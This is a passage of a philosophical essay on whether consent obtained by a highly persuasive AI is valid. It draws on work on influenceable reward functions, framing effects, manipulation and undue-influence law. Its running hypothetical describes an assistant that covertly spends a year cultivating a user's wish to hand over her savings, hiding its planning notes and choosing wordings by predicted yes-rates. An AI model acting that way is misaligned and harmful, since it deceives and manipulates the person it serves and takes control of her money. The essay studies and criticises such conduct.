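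Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that a desire to rely on AI can grow without anyone trying to cultivate it. In two experiments, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, but the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, including those who had wanted a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal. The effect of such experience on delegation is less clear. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing tasks to AI agents, calls for long-term research on whether people keep the same limits on AI authority after delegation has gone well.

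### Can the final request be faultless?

The assistant's plain question, taken alone, may be exactly what a scrupulous asker would have said. Any fault lies in what the assistant did over the preceding year. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Situating Vulnerability* that when chatbots behave like caring companions, harm often comes from the pattern of the relationship, even though each message looks fine.

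*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, holds that a user, however well informed, has not consented if the decision was never truly theirs. That seems right about the worst cases, but anyone judging consent still needs a way to recognize them, since hidden influences affect nearly everyone's decisions.

Under Enoch's account, the judge can look for an injustice that undermined Ana's autonomy. This injustice must be a wrong that one can identify separately from the undermining itself, or the account would be circular. Several wrongs are candidates. The assistant hid its purpose, timed its remarks for evenings when she was tired, and pursued its own plan while she thought it was working for her. She could complain about all of this even if she had never come to want anything new.

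If Ana had come to trust the assistant through a year of ordinary help, with no plan behind it, it would be hard to find any such wrong, and her consent should probably stand. The company might still be at fault if it knew its product had this effect and relied on it. If the assistant had instead announced in January that it hoped to manage her savings, and argued for this openly, it would have the same defense as a salesperson, that Ana knew to be on her guard.

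We can't distinguish these cases by Ana's feelings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, includes criteria for deciding when a chatbot has distorted someone's values. A change counts as genuine moral learning if the person reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents their values. This is a sensible rule for someone who has only the conversation as evidence, but Ana might pass it easily if the AI had carefully cultivated her desires. The planning notes would be much better evidence.

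### Two Anas who disagree

Before the year began, Ana would have hated the idea of being led to hand over her savings, but afterward she is glad she was. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this kind of disagreement mathematically.

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the situations that can arise, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. The AI aims to maximize total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants, and in the usual version it never changes. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ.

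A small invented example shows the difficulty. In year one, the assistant either leaves Ana's wishes alone or cultivates a wish to delegate. In year two it asks her plainly, and she agrees only if it has cultivated the wish. The two Anas score these outcomes as follows:

| Assistant's course | Judge | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | Earlier Ana | 5 | 5 | 10 |
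| Leave her alone | Later Ana | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cultivate the wish | Earlier Ana | 3 | −6 | −3 |
| Cultivate the wish | Later Ana | 5 | 9 | 14 |

The total to be maximized is R_θ(year one) + R_θ(year two), but the formula doesn't specify whether to use earlier Ana's θ or later Ana's. Earlier Ana prefers to be left alone, by 10 to −3, while later Ana prefers the cultivation, by 14 to 4. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by every reward function the person might come to have.

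A natural suggestion is to have Ana judge each year as she lives through it. Cultivating the wish then scores 3 from the earlier Ana and 9 from the later Ana, a total of 12, compared with 10 for leaving her alone. An assistant that cared only about her satisfaction at each moment would therefore cultivate the wish, even without malice or a share of the fees.

### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

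Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximize. The table applies each notion to Ana's case and gives their main objection to it.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Choice in Ana's case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever she is at each moment | Cultivate, 12 to 10 | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Whoever she ends up being | Cultivate, 14 to 10 | Ignores all her earlier selves |
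| Initial reward | Whoever she was at the start | Leave alone, 10 to −3 | Can lock in her first wishes |
| Natural shifts | Whoever she would have been without the AI | Leave alone, 10 to −3 | Gives up on helping her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | Her self at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Leave alone | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | Her present self, one step at a time | Leave alone, 5 to 3 | Ignores delayed harm, as with clickbait |
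| Privileged reward | One self chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every self she could become, each with a veto | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

Most of these notions protect Ana, which makes them look better than they are. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but Ana is now frightened of money, and a year of patient teaching would turn her into someone who enjoys managing it. She would dread the lessons beforehand and be grateful for them later. The notions that ruled out cultivating her wish to delegate would now rule out teaching her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They note that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable.

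They conclude that all eight notions either encourage influence people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. Even relying on someone's initial wishes doesn't reliably prevent influence. In one example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. These deliberately simple examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume complete knowledge of people's reward functions and how these change, so the difficulty would remain even for an AI that understood Ana perfectly.

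### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

More recent work mostly extends this result. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI's designers need to understand what caused a change in someone's moral preferences before the AI follows it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the question to whole populations whose values shift.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, come closest to an answer. They object that giving every possible self a veto would usually mean doing nothing, and they think some influence on people's preferences is unavoidable. Their AI would still try to improve a person's well-being, but within limits on how far it may shift her preferences and beliefs and how much conflict it may create among her urges, goals, commitments and values. The limit on conflict might not help Ana, because her new wish could fit with everything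 else she cares about. A limit on the total shift would have caught the year of small remarks, if someone could measure the shift and decide how much was too much. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point and leave such choices open.

Judging Ana's consent is easier than designing the assistant, because the judge doesn't have to let either the earlier or the later Ana decide everything. The later Ana is the only one who exists now, and she decides what happens to her savings. But the assistant needed the earlier Ana's agreement to spend a year shaping her desires, and it never asked. It therefore shouldn't rely on the resulting consent, though the later Ana remains free to make other arrangements for her savings.

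She might also learn about the planning notes and decide that she wants the arrangement anyway. Enoch allows that people can make a compromised desire their own by knowingly endorsing it. He adds that their motives for endorsing it must also be sound, which will be hard to establish if the assistant has spent a year shaping those motives too.

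## Testing whether the person would have agreed under fair conditions

An assessor can't rely on how satisfied Ana is with her consent, but they can change the conditions and see whether her answer changes. Fair asking conditions are the information, time, outside advice and wording under which an answer counts as the person's own. The assessor can run the six tests below, in order, to look for differences between Ana's yes and what she would say under those conditions. If she withdraws her consent at any step, the assessor can stop, because her actual refusal decides the question.

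### If she knew how the assistant got her yes

The assessor shows Ana both wordings, the predicted 90% and 40%, and any planning notes, then asks whether her answer stands. This puts Breakey's sunlight test into practice instead of only imagining the disclosure. The test catches influence that works only while hidden, and it takes little effort if the asker kept records.

The assessor learns less if Ana still agrees, because some influences keep working after people learn about them. The home buyers who know why the house smells of cookies still like the house. Samuel Director argues in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* that telling patients about framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same facts depending on the description, wouldn't remove those effects. He quotes the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who finds little evidence that people lose their biases when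 they are taught about them. The test can also mislead the assessor if Ana is so annoyed by what she reads that she turns down an arrangement she would otherwise want.

### If the assistant had used another fair wording

In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang says that a person's consent is free of a framing effect if she would still have consented under any alternate frame. He distinguishes this test from asking what she would say if she were immune to framing, which is very hard to find out.

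His version is also hard to run. Ana can't hear 20 wordings as if each were the first. The assessor could try each wording on a different group of people like her, but that gives only the rate of agreement for each group. If 45% of every group agrees, the same kind of person might be agreeing each time regardless of the wording, or nearly everyone's answer might depend on the wording. A predictive model of Ana could estimate her answer to all 20, but the assessor would then be relying on the model's predictions instead of her own answers, and the assistant probably has the best model of her.

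Chwang would rather remove the framing effect than measure it. He cites a study in which the effect disappeared when people making medical decisions filled in a short questionnaire, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option and the information that mattered most to them. Blumenthal-Barby's doubts are mainly about teaching people about bias, so they are only a weak objection to this method. Chwang has less faith in giving people both descriptions, because they may cling to whichever comes first, which would make "90% survival, 10% mortality" and the same figures in reverse order two more frames.

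Changing the wording will not expose a problem that all the versions share, such as a missing fact or a wish that the assistant cultivated.

### If she had heard the best case against it

An independent adviser with access to the same records as the assistant now argues that Ana should refuse. This is the natural check on an assistant that mentioned the 40 facts supporting its request and left out the other 60.

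The result depends on the adviser's skill. AI has out-persuaded even elite debaters in experiments, so a human adviser with the better case might still lose to the assistant. An AI adviser could match the assistant's skill, but it could also manipulate Ana into refusing. Having the adviser write the objections down would be safer, because Ana could then read them at her own pace. Even excellent objections may not help if a year of conversation has taught her to find money tedious, because she would understand them and still want someone else to deal with it.

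### After a delay, or with someone else asking

A break from the assistant reveals whether a person agreed because of something temporary, such as a passing mood or the pull of a lively conversation. The break has to be long enough for the effect to fade. In the earlier example of a year of small remarks, Ana's willingness took five weeks to fall below the level needed for a yes, so a two-week cooling-off period would have been too short. But over a very long break people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so Ana should have the written proposal in front of her when she answers again.

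The assessor could also have a bank clerk put the proposal to Ana, with the assistant still managing the money if she agrees. If she refuses, she may have said yes to the assistant out of a wish to please it or a habit of going along with it. But it can be reasonable to consider who is asking, as when people lend a car to a sister on terms they would refuse a stranger. If Ana has good grounds for trusting the assistant's judgment, the fact that it made the proposal is a reason to accept. And if the assistant had cultivated the wish that led her to agree, she would still have that wish when the clerk asked, and would agree again.

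### If she looked back on it later

The advantage of asking Ana a year later is that she then knows what the arrangement is like. Asking people later will identify some consents that they come to regret.

However, later endorsement can't validate consent by itself because, as Byrnes remarks, successful brainwashing also leaves its victims glad that it was done to them. He concludes that people should ideally judge an influence before undergoing it. Suppose 90 of every 100 people who decided freely are glad a year later, and so are 90 of every 100 whom an asker thoroughly indoctrinated. Ana's gladness then has an evidential value of 1 and can't help an assessor tell which group she belongs to.

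Someone can be content afterward with a treatment that wronged her. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, imagines a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment to refusing blood transfusions. If her religion forbids accepting blood but doesn't hold that it is bad to have received it, she might wake from a transfusion perfectly happy about it, even though the doctors had acted against a commitment central to her life.

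Regret can also be misleading. If the markets fall by 20 percent, Ana may wish she had never signed, even if the assistant asked her fairly. Her later view is more useful if she forms it away from the assistant and after reading its notes, so this test works better when combined with the others.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, builds a definition of manipulation out of similar materials. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person's behavior further away from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Someone is in those conditions if she

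1. has been presented with all the available information relevant to the choice, and
2. has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney wants researchers to be able to put real people in them, at least roughly. "Available" information means information available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. The person has been presented with this information, but she has limited time and may deliberate badly or draw the wrong conclusions. Nobody knows what a perfectly rational Ana would want, and Tarsney worries that regulators who claimed to know would end up imposing their own values on her.

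In deciding what to endorse, the informed Ana judges what the actual Ana should do, given how little the actual Ana knows. The informed Ana doesn't need to read the contract again, but she might well want the actual Ana to read it before signing.

To decide whether a statement moved Ana further from what she would choose if informed, Tarsney compares what she did with what she would have done if the speaker had not intervened. Ana would have kept managing her own savings. The assistant's wording is manipulative if it tends to make her delegate and she would think that worse if informed. If she would instead think delegating better, the wording isn't manipulative, even though the assistant chose it for its effect. On Klenk's account, it would be manipulative in both cases. Tarsney prefers to judge by effects because people can then assess an AI system without settling whether it has beliefs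 or intentions.

Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to Tarsney's parallel definition of deception, which covers statements that lead people away from the beliefs they would endorse. Berger thinks the definition includes simple, less dangerous cases along with strategic ones, and gives researchers little idea what to look for inside a system. The same complaint applies to manipulation, since an honest mistake about fees could lead Ana to a choice she would reject under fair conditions. This breadth does little harm when assessing consent, because Ana's consent is in doubt whether the assistant made a mistake or schemed, and an assessor can consider its motives separately.

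Two gaps matter more in Ana's case. The assistant's predictions and planning notes aren't on the public internet, so she could be in semi-ideal conditions without seeing them. Adding the asker's records to the information she must receive would fix this. The other gap is harder to close, because better information and more time don't change her desires. If the assistant spent a year teaching her to want the arrangement, she may still want it once she is informed.

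Tarsney notes that comparing people's original choices, their choices after hearing an AI and their choices under semi-ideal conditions would take thousands of hours for a single AI model. An assessor examining one person's choice, with $200,000 at stake, has much less work to do.

### Ana and the twenty wordings

Suppose an assessor has 20 fair wordings of the request, all true, clear and complete about fees and risks. Suppose the assessor can also somehow learn how Ana would answer each one if it were the only one she heard, both before and after reading the opposing adviser's objections. The table gives four invented results.

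| Yes before the adviser | Yes after the adviser | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | She wants the arrangement, and neither the wording nor the objections matter much |
| 19 of 20 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | She agreed because she hadn't heard an objection that matters to her |
| 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | The wording decided her answer, and she mostly refuses once she hears the objections |
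| 9 of 20 (45%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | She was unsure, and the objections turned out weaker than she had feared |

The two numbers together are more informative than either alone. Someone who saw only the first column couldn't tell an Ana who hadn't heard a serious objection from one who had made up her mind, or an Ana who was reassured by the objections from one who was put off by them.

Ana's original yes to the wording with the 90% prediction is compatible with all four results. If the assessor found the third, her yes would look very weak, since she would have refused most fair versions of the request even before hearing the other side. The 45 percent share measures how much her answer depends on the wording, not how willing she was, and people who want quite different things can have the same share. Chwang points out that of two patients who agree when they see the risks in a pie chart and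 refuse when they hear about a 10% death rate, perhaps only one really wants the operation.

### Who writes the wordings?

Suppose there are 100 fair wordings, and Ana would say yes to 45 of them. If the assistant chooses the 20 for the test, it can pick only wordings she would accept, and she passes with 100%. A rival firm could pick 20 she would refuse, giving her a score of zero. Whoever chooses the wordings can therefore get any result between these extremes without using an unfair one. If the 20 were drawn at random, she would accept about 9, and almost always between 5 and 13.

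Chwang's standard requires that Ana would agree under *any* alternate frame, which amounts to letting the rival choose the frame. Even if Ana would accept 95 of the 100 wordings, the rival could choose one of the five she would refuse. A superhumanly persuasive rival could search millions of fair-sounding sentences for one that would make her refuse, so hardly anyone's consent would meet the standard.

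Drawing at random from wordings written by both sides seems better, as long as neither side can fill the pool with small variations on its favorite. Each side might write 50, for example. If Ana can be talked into either answer, she will probably say yes to most of the assistant's wordings and no to most of the rival's, and score near 50%. If her mind is made up, the side that disagrees with her will struggle to find a fair wording that changes it. The assistant also shouldn't see the pool in advance, or it could prepare her for the test.

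Somebody still has to decide which wordings count as fair. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, suggests that one reason to exclude a wording is that it leaves people understanding less than a logically equivalent one would. If people consistently understand less after hearing about death rates than after hearing about survival rates, the death rate may not be an adequate description for getting consent. An assessor could check for this by asking people a few questions about the fees after each wording.

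### Hypothetical consent and actual consent

All of these tests concern what Ana would have said, which many philosophers think is irrelevant because consent is a power that a person has to actually exercise. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for someone who is thirsty. He also mentions a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking.

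Enoch replies that consent matters for at least two reasons. One, which he calls nonalienation, is that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments. The unconscious Christian Scientist would refuse a transfusion if she were awake, and so would an unconscious patient who is terrified of needles. Transfusing the Christian Scientist seems worse, because her refusal would come from something she identifies with, whereas the other patient may regard his fear as a nuisance. What a person would say can therefore be relevant to nonalienation even though she has said nothing.

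The other reason is sovereignty, or having the last say. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments are at stake, but he is entitled to decide what goes on his dinner. If he has asked for the salt, it does not matter that he would have decided otherwise under other conditions. On his view, hypothetical consent can answer the concern about alienation but never the concern about sovereignty.

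Another objection is that hypothetical consent adds no justification of its own. If an unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion directly. Enoch answers that she might agree because she fears death, trusts doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and that the doctors don't need to know which. Similarly, an assessor doesn't need to know why Ana would agree under fair conditions, unless they suspect that the assistant supplied the reason.

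The tests also rely less on hypothetical consent than its critics suppose. Ana actually said yes, and the assessor uses her hypothetical answers only as evidence about whether that yes was her own. Enoch allows that hypothetical consent could serve as evidence in this way even if critics were right that it justifies nothing by itself.

Sovereignty still limits what an assessor may do with the results. If Ana had refused, the assistant couldn't proceed just because she would have accepted 18 of 20 fair wordings. If she agreed but her score is poor, the assessor should tell her what the tests found and ask her again under better conditions, rather than announce that her real answer is no, because her new answer would be actual consent or an actual refusal.

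### If reflection has no single result

Byrnes discusses judging an AI's influence by where a person would end up after unlimited reflection in good circumstances. He thinks the idea is worth considering, but asks whether such reflection has a definite result and whether a person with infinite time would go crazy.

Tarsney gives people a realistic amount of time rather than an infinite amount, but even a week of reading might not lead to one answer. Suppose Ana would agree if she read the evidence about fees before the evidence about her own past mistakes with money, but refuse if she read them in the opposite order. She would then have no single choice that she would endorse, so nothing the assistant said could lead her away from it. Tarsney's definition would therefore offer the least protection to undecided people, who are the easiest to persuade.

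Attempts to correct for bias may themselves influence the decision. Chwang imagines a patient who consents however the choice is framed if told to think like a scientist, but refuses however it is framed if told to think like an insurance agent. He knows of no evidence that this happens, and would respond by warning the patient about that effect too.

An assessor who finds such a split should report it instead of choosing one of the answers. If Ana's answer depends on the order in which she reads the material, she can reasonably choose either way, but the assistant shouldn't choose the order.

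### Waiters, sofas and cologne

Many ordinary agreements would fail these tests. Director imagines a waiter who refuses to bring a customer the salad she ordered because she would have chosen the steak if he had mentioned that special instead. People agree to sex partly because of someone's cologne, and buy a couch because the salesman says 90% last over five years rather than that 10% don't. Director thinks it would be absurd to call all these agreements invalid.

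Jason Hanna argues that a patient who would agree under one adequate description and refuse under another seems both to have given up her right and to have kept it. Director replies that people often decide for trivial reasons and that their decisions still deserve respect. Gelinas also denies that being prone to reverse a choice is enough to invalidate consent. In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor makes the related argument that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a person's decision less autonomous.

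Chwang accepts that someone influenced by a framing effect can validly buy a bicycle, but holds medicine to a higher standard because the stakes are usually higher and doctors know much more than patients. Director answers that buying a house is also high-stakes, and that car dealers know far more than their customers.

Director is right that failing a test can't by itself make consent invalid. The customer who might have had the steak was merely open to suggestion, and the waiter did nothing wrong. But in all of Director's examples, a human does the asking. Tarsney argues that people can tolerate mild manipulation from one another because their roughly equal intelligence and skill limit how far anyone can take advantage of it. The waiter didn't know that mentioning the salad would settle the order, whereas Ana's assistant had a forecast for each wording and used those forecasts to choose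 one.

A poor score should therefore count against consent mainly when the stakes are high and the asker chose how to ask based on its predictions. If a clerk had read Ana a standard form and she had later scored 9 out of 20, the clerk could fairly have relied on her yes.

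## Deciding whether validity fades gradually or fails past a threshold

Ana's score on the 20 wordings can be any number from 0 to 20, but her assistant either has permission to manage her savings or doesn't, so someone has to decide how the score determines permission. They might think that consent gradually loses force as the asker's skill grows, or that it keeps its full force up to some limit and then loses it. They might also think that nobody can consent to anything if the asker is skilled enough.

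### The surgeon and the patient

All of these views have to allow for valid consent to surgery. A surgeon knows far more about an operation than her patient does, and she has had the same conversation so often that she can usually guess his answer, but his consent is still valid. Dougherty warns that malpractice would be widespread if consent required patients to understand everything their doctors must disclose. A capability gap can't invalidate consent by itself, so something else must be present when consent across such a gap is invalid.

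A conflict of interest doesn't seem to explain the problem. A surgeon whose hospital pays her for each operation gains whenever a patient agrees, but her patients can still consent. Kumar's babysitter faced the problem despite having nothing to gain.

Being unable to check what the asker says doesn't seem to be enough to make consent invalid. Most patients can't check a surgeon's advice themselves, though they can get a second opinion. Someone with appendicitis on an island with only one surgeon couldn't get a second opinion, but could surely still validly consent to having their appendix out.

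The best candidate for a threshold is reliable control of the person's answer. Taylor describes a patient who will not take any drug with sexual side effects. His physician prescribes one for his blood pressure, falsely tells him that it has none, and he takes it. The physician really made the decision. Taylor distinguishes this control from mere ignorance with Dougherty's example of Candace, who asks Courtney to store antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would never knowingly store a dictator's property. If Candace hides the skis' history, she is directing Courtney's decision. If neither of them knows the history, Courtney is just as ignorant but nobody is directing her, so Taylor considers her still autonomous, although her ignorance can undermine her consent.

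A conflict of interest gives whoever is asking for consent a reason to use any control they have over the answer, and they are less likely to be caught if nobody can check their claims. Control also comes in degrees, since a surgeon can frighten some hesitant patients into agreeing but not all of them.

### Partly valid consent

If control comes in degrees, perhaps validity does too. Enoch writes of flaws that leave consent "less than fully normatively valid", and Bajaj and Tomlin explain in detail what that could mean. On the standard view, consent is either valid or invalid, and valid consent removes the other party's duty. They propose that severe coercion by a third party can leave consent partly valid, so that it weakens the duty without removing it. Acting on it would then be permissible only if there were also a strong enough independent reason to act.

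The same idea might apply to manipulation. Suppose Ana's cousin has frightened her into agreeing, and the assistant had no part in it. If the assistant's duty to leave her money alone has a strength of 100, and her frightened yes reduces it to 40, then moving her savings for a slightly better return, a reason of strength 10, would still be wrong. Accepting a pension offer that is worth $20,000 to her and expires tonight, a reason of strength 60, would be permissible, though it would have been wrong if she had said nothing.

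Ana would still have been wronged, because some of the duty remained. Renzo (2022) describes something similar in *Defective Normative Powers*. He distinguishes full-blooded consent from a defective kind, which also gives permission but may leave the recipient owing an apology, an explanation or compensation. He has a different defect in mind, in which the recipient isn't responsive to what the other person has actually decided.

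This approach is partly right about the cousin's case, since frightened agreement does seem to count for more than silence. It works less well when the asker did the manipulating. Bajaj and Tomlin accept that a coercer is not permitted to act on consent he coerced. They also report that Dougherty uses partial validity in cases of minor coercion to explain why some wrongs are less serious than others. By analogy, Ana's yes might make her assistant's conduct less serious than outright theft without permitting it.

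They also allow that a sincere request can supply the extra reason. In their example, someone threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. She doesn't mind which she loses, but she asks the bystander to smash the teapot, and her request makes it permissible for him to do so. The request has this effect only if nobody coerced her into making it. A superhumanly persuasive AI system could get people to make requests as easily as it could get them to agree.

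### Where a threshold could come from

Kershnar (2020), in *The Paradox of Consent*, argues that validity does not come in degrees, because valid consent eliminates a right and a person either has a right or lacks it. Bajaj and Tomlin would deny that valid consent has to eliminate a right. But even on their view, the assistant must either move the money or leave it, so they need a cutoff too.

Consent can become invalid at a threshold even when the pressure behind it varies by degree. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, compares a robber who says "your money or your life" with one who threatens only to mock his victim. Both put pressure on the victim, but only the threat of death controls his decision. Consent fails when control passes a certain level, and below that level it is fully valid. Millum adds that even controlling pressure can be legitimate, as when a woman tells her idle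 boyfriend to pay rent or move on.

Medicine and law treat competence as a threshold. *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) describes a test widely used in the United States, which requires patients to be able to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for them, and reason about their options. A patient who barely passes has the same right to decide as one who passes easily.

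Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the standard for competence should rise with the risk. Bromwich and Millum object that risk is not the same as difficulty. They imagine a woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will save her life, but she can't weigh the small risks and benefits of an extra X-ray. Under a standard that rises with risk, she could count as competent to decide about the X-ray, which she doesn't understand, but not about the surgery, which she does. She could also count as able to agree to surgery but unable to refuse it, which doesn't seem like an ability to decide.

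These are good objections to making competence depend on risk. But Buchanan and Brock also ask for greater certainty that the patient meets the standard when more is at stake, and the objections don't undermine that demand. Ana's abilities don't change with the sum of money involved, but the larger the sum, the surer other people should be that her consent is her own before they act on it.

### Weaker evidence, same question

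A defendant either committed a burglary or didn't, however strong the evidence is. Permission can be all-or-nothing in the same way, even if the evidence for it declines gradually. The table uses the evidential value introduced earlier. Its figures are invented, and it assumes even odds beforehand that Ana would endorse the proposal under fair conditions.

The required level depends on how much worse it is to act on a bad yes than to hold back needlessly. If it is *k* times worse, an assessor should require the chance that she would endorse the proposal to exceed *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). For example, if *k* is 1.5 for a trial with $1,000, 3 for managing all $200,000, and 9 for an irrevocable transfer, the required chances are 60%, 75% and 90%.

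| Asker | Endorsers who say yes | Others who say yes | Evidential value | Chance of endorsement after a yes | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with a standard form | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 80% | Trial, full management |
| Skilled salesperson | 90% | 45% | 2.0 | 67% | Trial only |
| AI optimizing for a yes | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 52% | None of the three |
| AI with almost total control | 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 50% | None of the three |

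The changes from one row to the next are small, but each proposal has a point at which a yes stops being enough. That point comes sooner when the stakes are higher. Skill doesn't move an asker down the table. The unusually good explainer from the earlier example would pass all three tests.

Like hypothetical consent, the numbers can count against someone's actual consent but can't replace it. Even if 90 of every 100 people like Ana would endorse full management, the assistant may not take over her savings without her agreement. Kershnar would have trouble explaining why, because he concludes that in practice people shouldn't treat consent as morally significant, except perhaps as fallible evidence of what makes someone's life go better. On that view, a system that already had better evidence would have little reason to ask for consent.

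The comparison with the burglary has a limit. Ana may have agreed partly because she disliked managing money and partly because of the wording, and there may be no fact about which reason was decisive. Validity itself may then be a matter of degree, and the assessor is choosing a threshold, as the law does with competence.

### If the asker could get a yes to almost anything

A yes at the bottom of the table is almost useless as evidence, but that doesn't necessarily mean that nobody can give such an asker permission for anything.

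Bard (2023), in *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, comes close to this for medical research, where she wants the United States to ban persuasive AI from obtaining consent. Ethics boards must approve in advance whatever researchers show to possible volunteers, but a system that adapts to each person has no fixed content for them to approve. It might appear to one volunteer as a prominent scientist and to another as a movie star. Bard adds that even its programmers could not explain how it influenced anyone.

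Her argument is mainly about what reviewers can detect. Some volunteers might consent validly to such a system, but nobody could tell which. That is a good reason for a ban where a human can ask instead and where, as Bard stresses, the research isn't designed to benefit the volunteer, but it doesn't show that valid consent is impossible.

The stronger conclusion also requires an asker who can persuade people of an extraordinarily wide range of things. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, predicts that an AI could turn someone against a longtime adviser. Its author adds that this doesn't mean an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, and doubts that an AI would need that much persuasive power to reach its goals. An asker might be able to persuade Ana to hand over her savings but have no chance of persuading her to give up her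 children. Her consent would then be in doubt for some proposals but not others.

The collapse view is harder to defend when the system proposes something good for the person. Suppose a system with almost total control over a man offers him a life-saving operation that he would have begged any surgeon to perform. It asks him plainly and he says yes, but on the collapse view he has not consented. The system would have to leave him to die or treat him like an unconscious patient, whom doctors may save without asking. One of Kumar's readers would welcome something like the second option from a superintelligence devoted to his welfare. But if the man's consent is invalid, his refusal may be invalid too, and people would then lose their veto over the systems most able to overpower them.

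It would be better to say that the person's consent loses force but her refusal does not. This seems to invite the objection that Bromwich and Millum raised about the woman with appendicitis, since Ana would be able to refuse but not to agree. Unlike in that case, though, Ana's ability to decide is intact. She could give the same permission to a bank clerk tomorrow, so the defect is in her dealings with the AI system.

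There are also reasons to keep asking for consent from people whose agreement proves little. Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, considers people who fall well short of full autonomy, such as some people with dementia or addiction. Asking for their consent can help them keep or develop the ability to decide, and sometimes lets them slow down or reshape a plan that others will carry out anyway. He also warns that asking can be manipulative, as when someone exploits a generous person who is anxious about saying no.

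### Power the asker doesn't use

The man who wanted the operation consented to a system that could have got his consent even if he hadn't wanted it. Political philosophers who follow Philip Pettit think such unused power matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), they hold that a slaveholder dominates the people he enslaves even if he never interferes with them, because he could. On this view, a promise to be gentle doesn't reduce domination, because only outside checks can.

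Marilyn Friedman's objection fits Ana's case well. Naturally persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings, but it seems absurd to say that they dominate everyone they could fool. Caregivers could also harm the people they look after, though most would never consider it. One reply is to count only what someone could do without risking a penalty. Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019) argues that defining domination as a mere capacity to interfere either covers far too much or becomes a definition based on actual interference.

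Even if Ana has a complaint about living under such power, her consent may still be valid. An employee whose boss could fire him at will can still validly sell the boss his car. We might worry that he agreed out of fear, because a threat can work without anyone making it. But an argument that the assistant never uses has no effect on Ana, unless she gives in early because she has heard that resisting the assistant is hopeless.

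It matters what the asker would have done if the person had refused. Suppose 50 of every 100 people would agree to a plain request. One system asks plainly and accepts the other 50 refusals. Another also asks plainly, but keeps persuading anyone who refuses until they agree. The 50 who agreed at once gave the same answer for the same reasons in both cases, so their consent seems equally valid. Similarly, in Frankfurt's example, Jones is responsible for acting on his own decision, even though Black would have intervened if Jones had decided otherwise. But the second system gets all 100 people to agree, and none of them ever had a veto.

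An outsider who sees one person consent can't tell whether the system used its persuasive power to get that consent. How often people refuse is more informative. If a system has asked thousands of people for control of their savings and nobody has ever refused, an assessor should doubt that it refrained from using that power.

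## Using undue influence law to decide who must prove the consent was free

An assessor may have good reason to doubt Ana's consent but too little evidence to settle the matter. If she has to prove that her assistant manipulated her, she may well lose, because the company that runs it holds the predictions and planning notes. English courts have faced similar difficulties for more than two hundred years, usually in cases about the influence of a husband, priest or nephew. Under the doctrine of undue influence, they can set aside an agreement when one party's influence displaced the other's free judgment. In some cases they also require the influential party to produce evidence that the other person decided freely.

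### How the burden of proof moves

The leading modern account of undue influence is Lord Nicholls's speech in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. He describes two broad forms of unacceptable conduct. The first is overt pressure, such as unlawful threats, and the second is taking unfair advantage of influence that one person has acquired over another. The second form may involve no visible persuasion, because people often agree to whatever someone they trust proposes.

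Anyone who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. Since quiet influence leaves little direct evidence, the courts also allow a claimant to rely on an inference:

1. She proves that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
2. She proves that the transaction "calls for explanation", meaning that the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily account for it.
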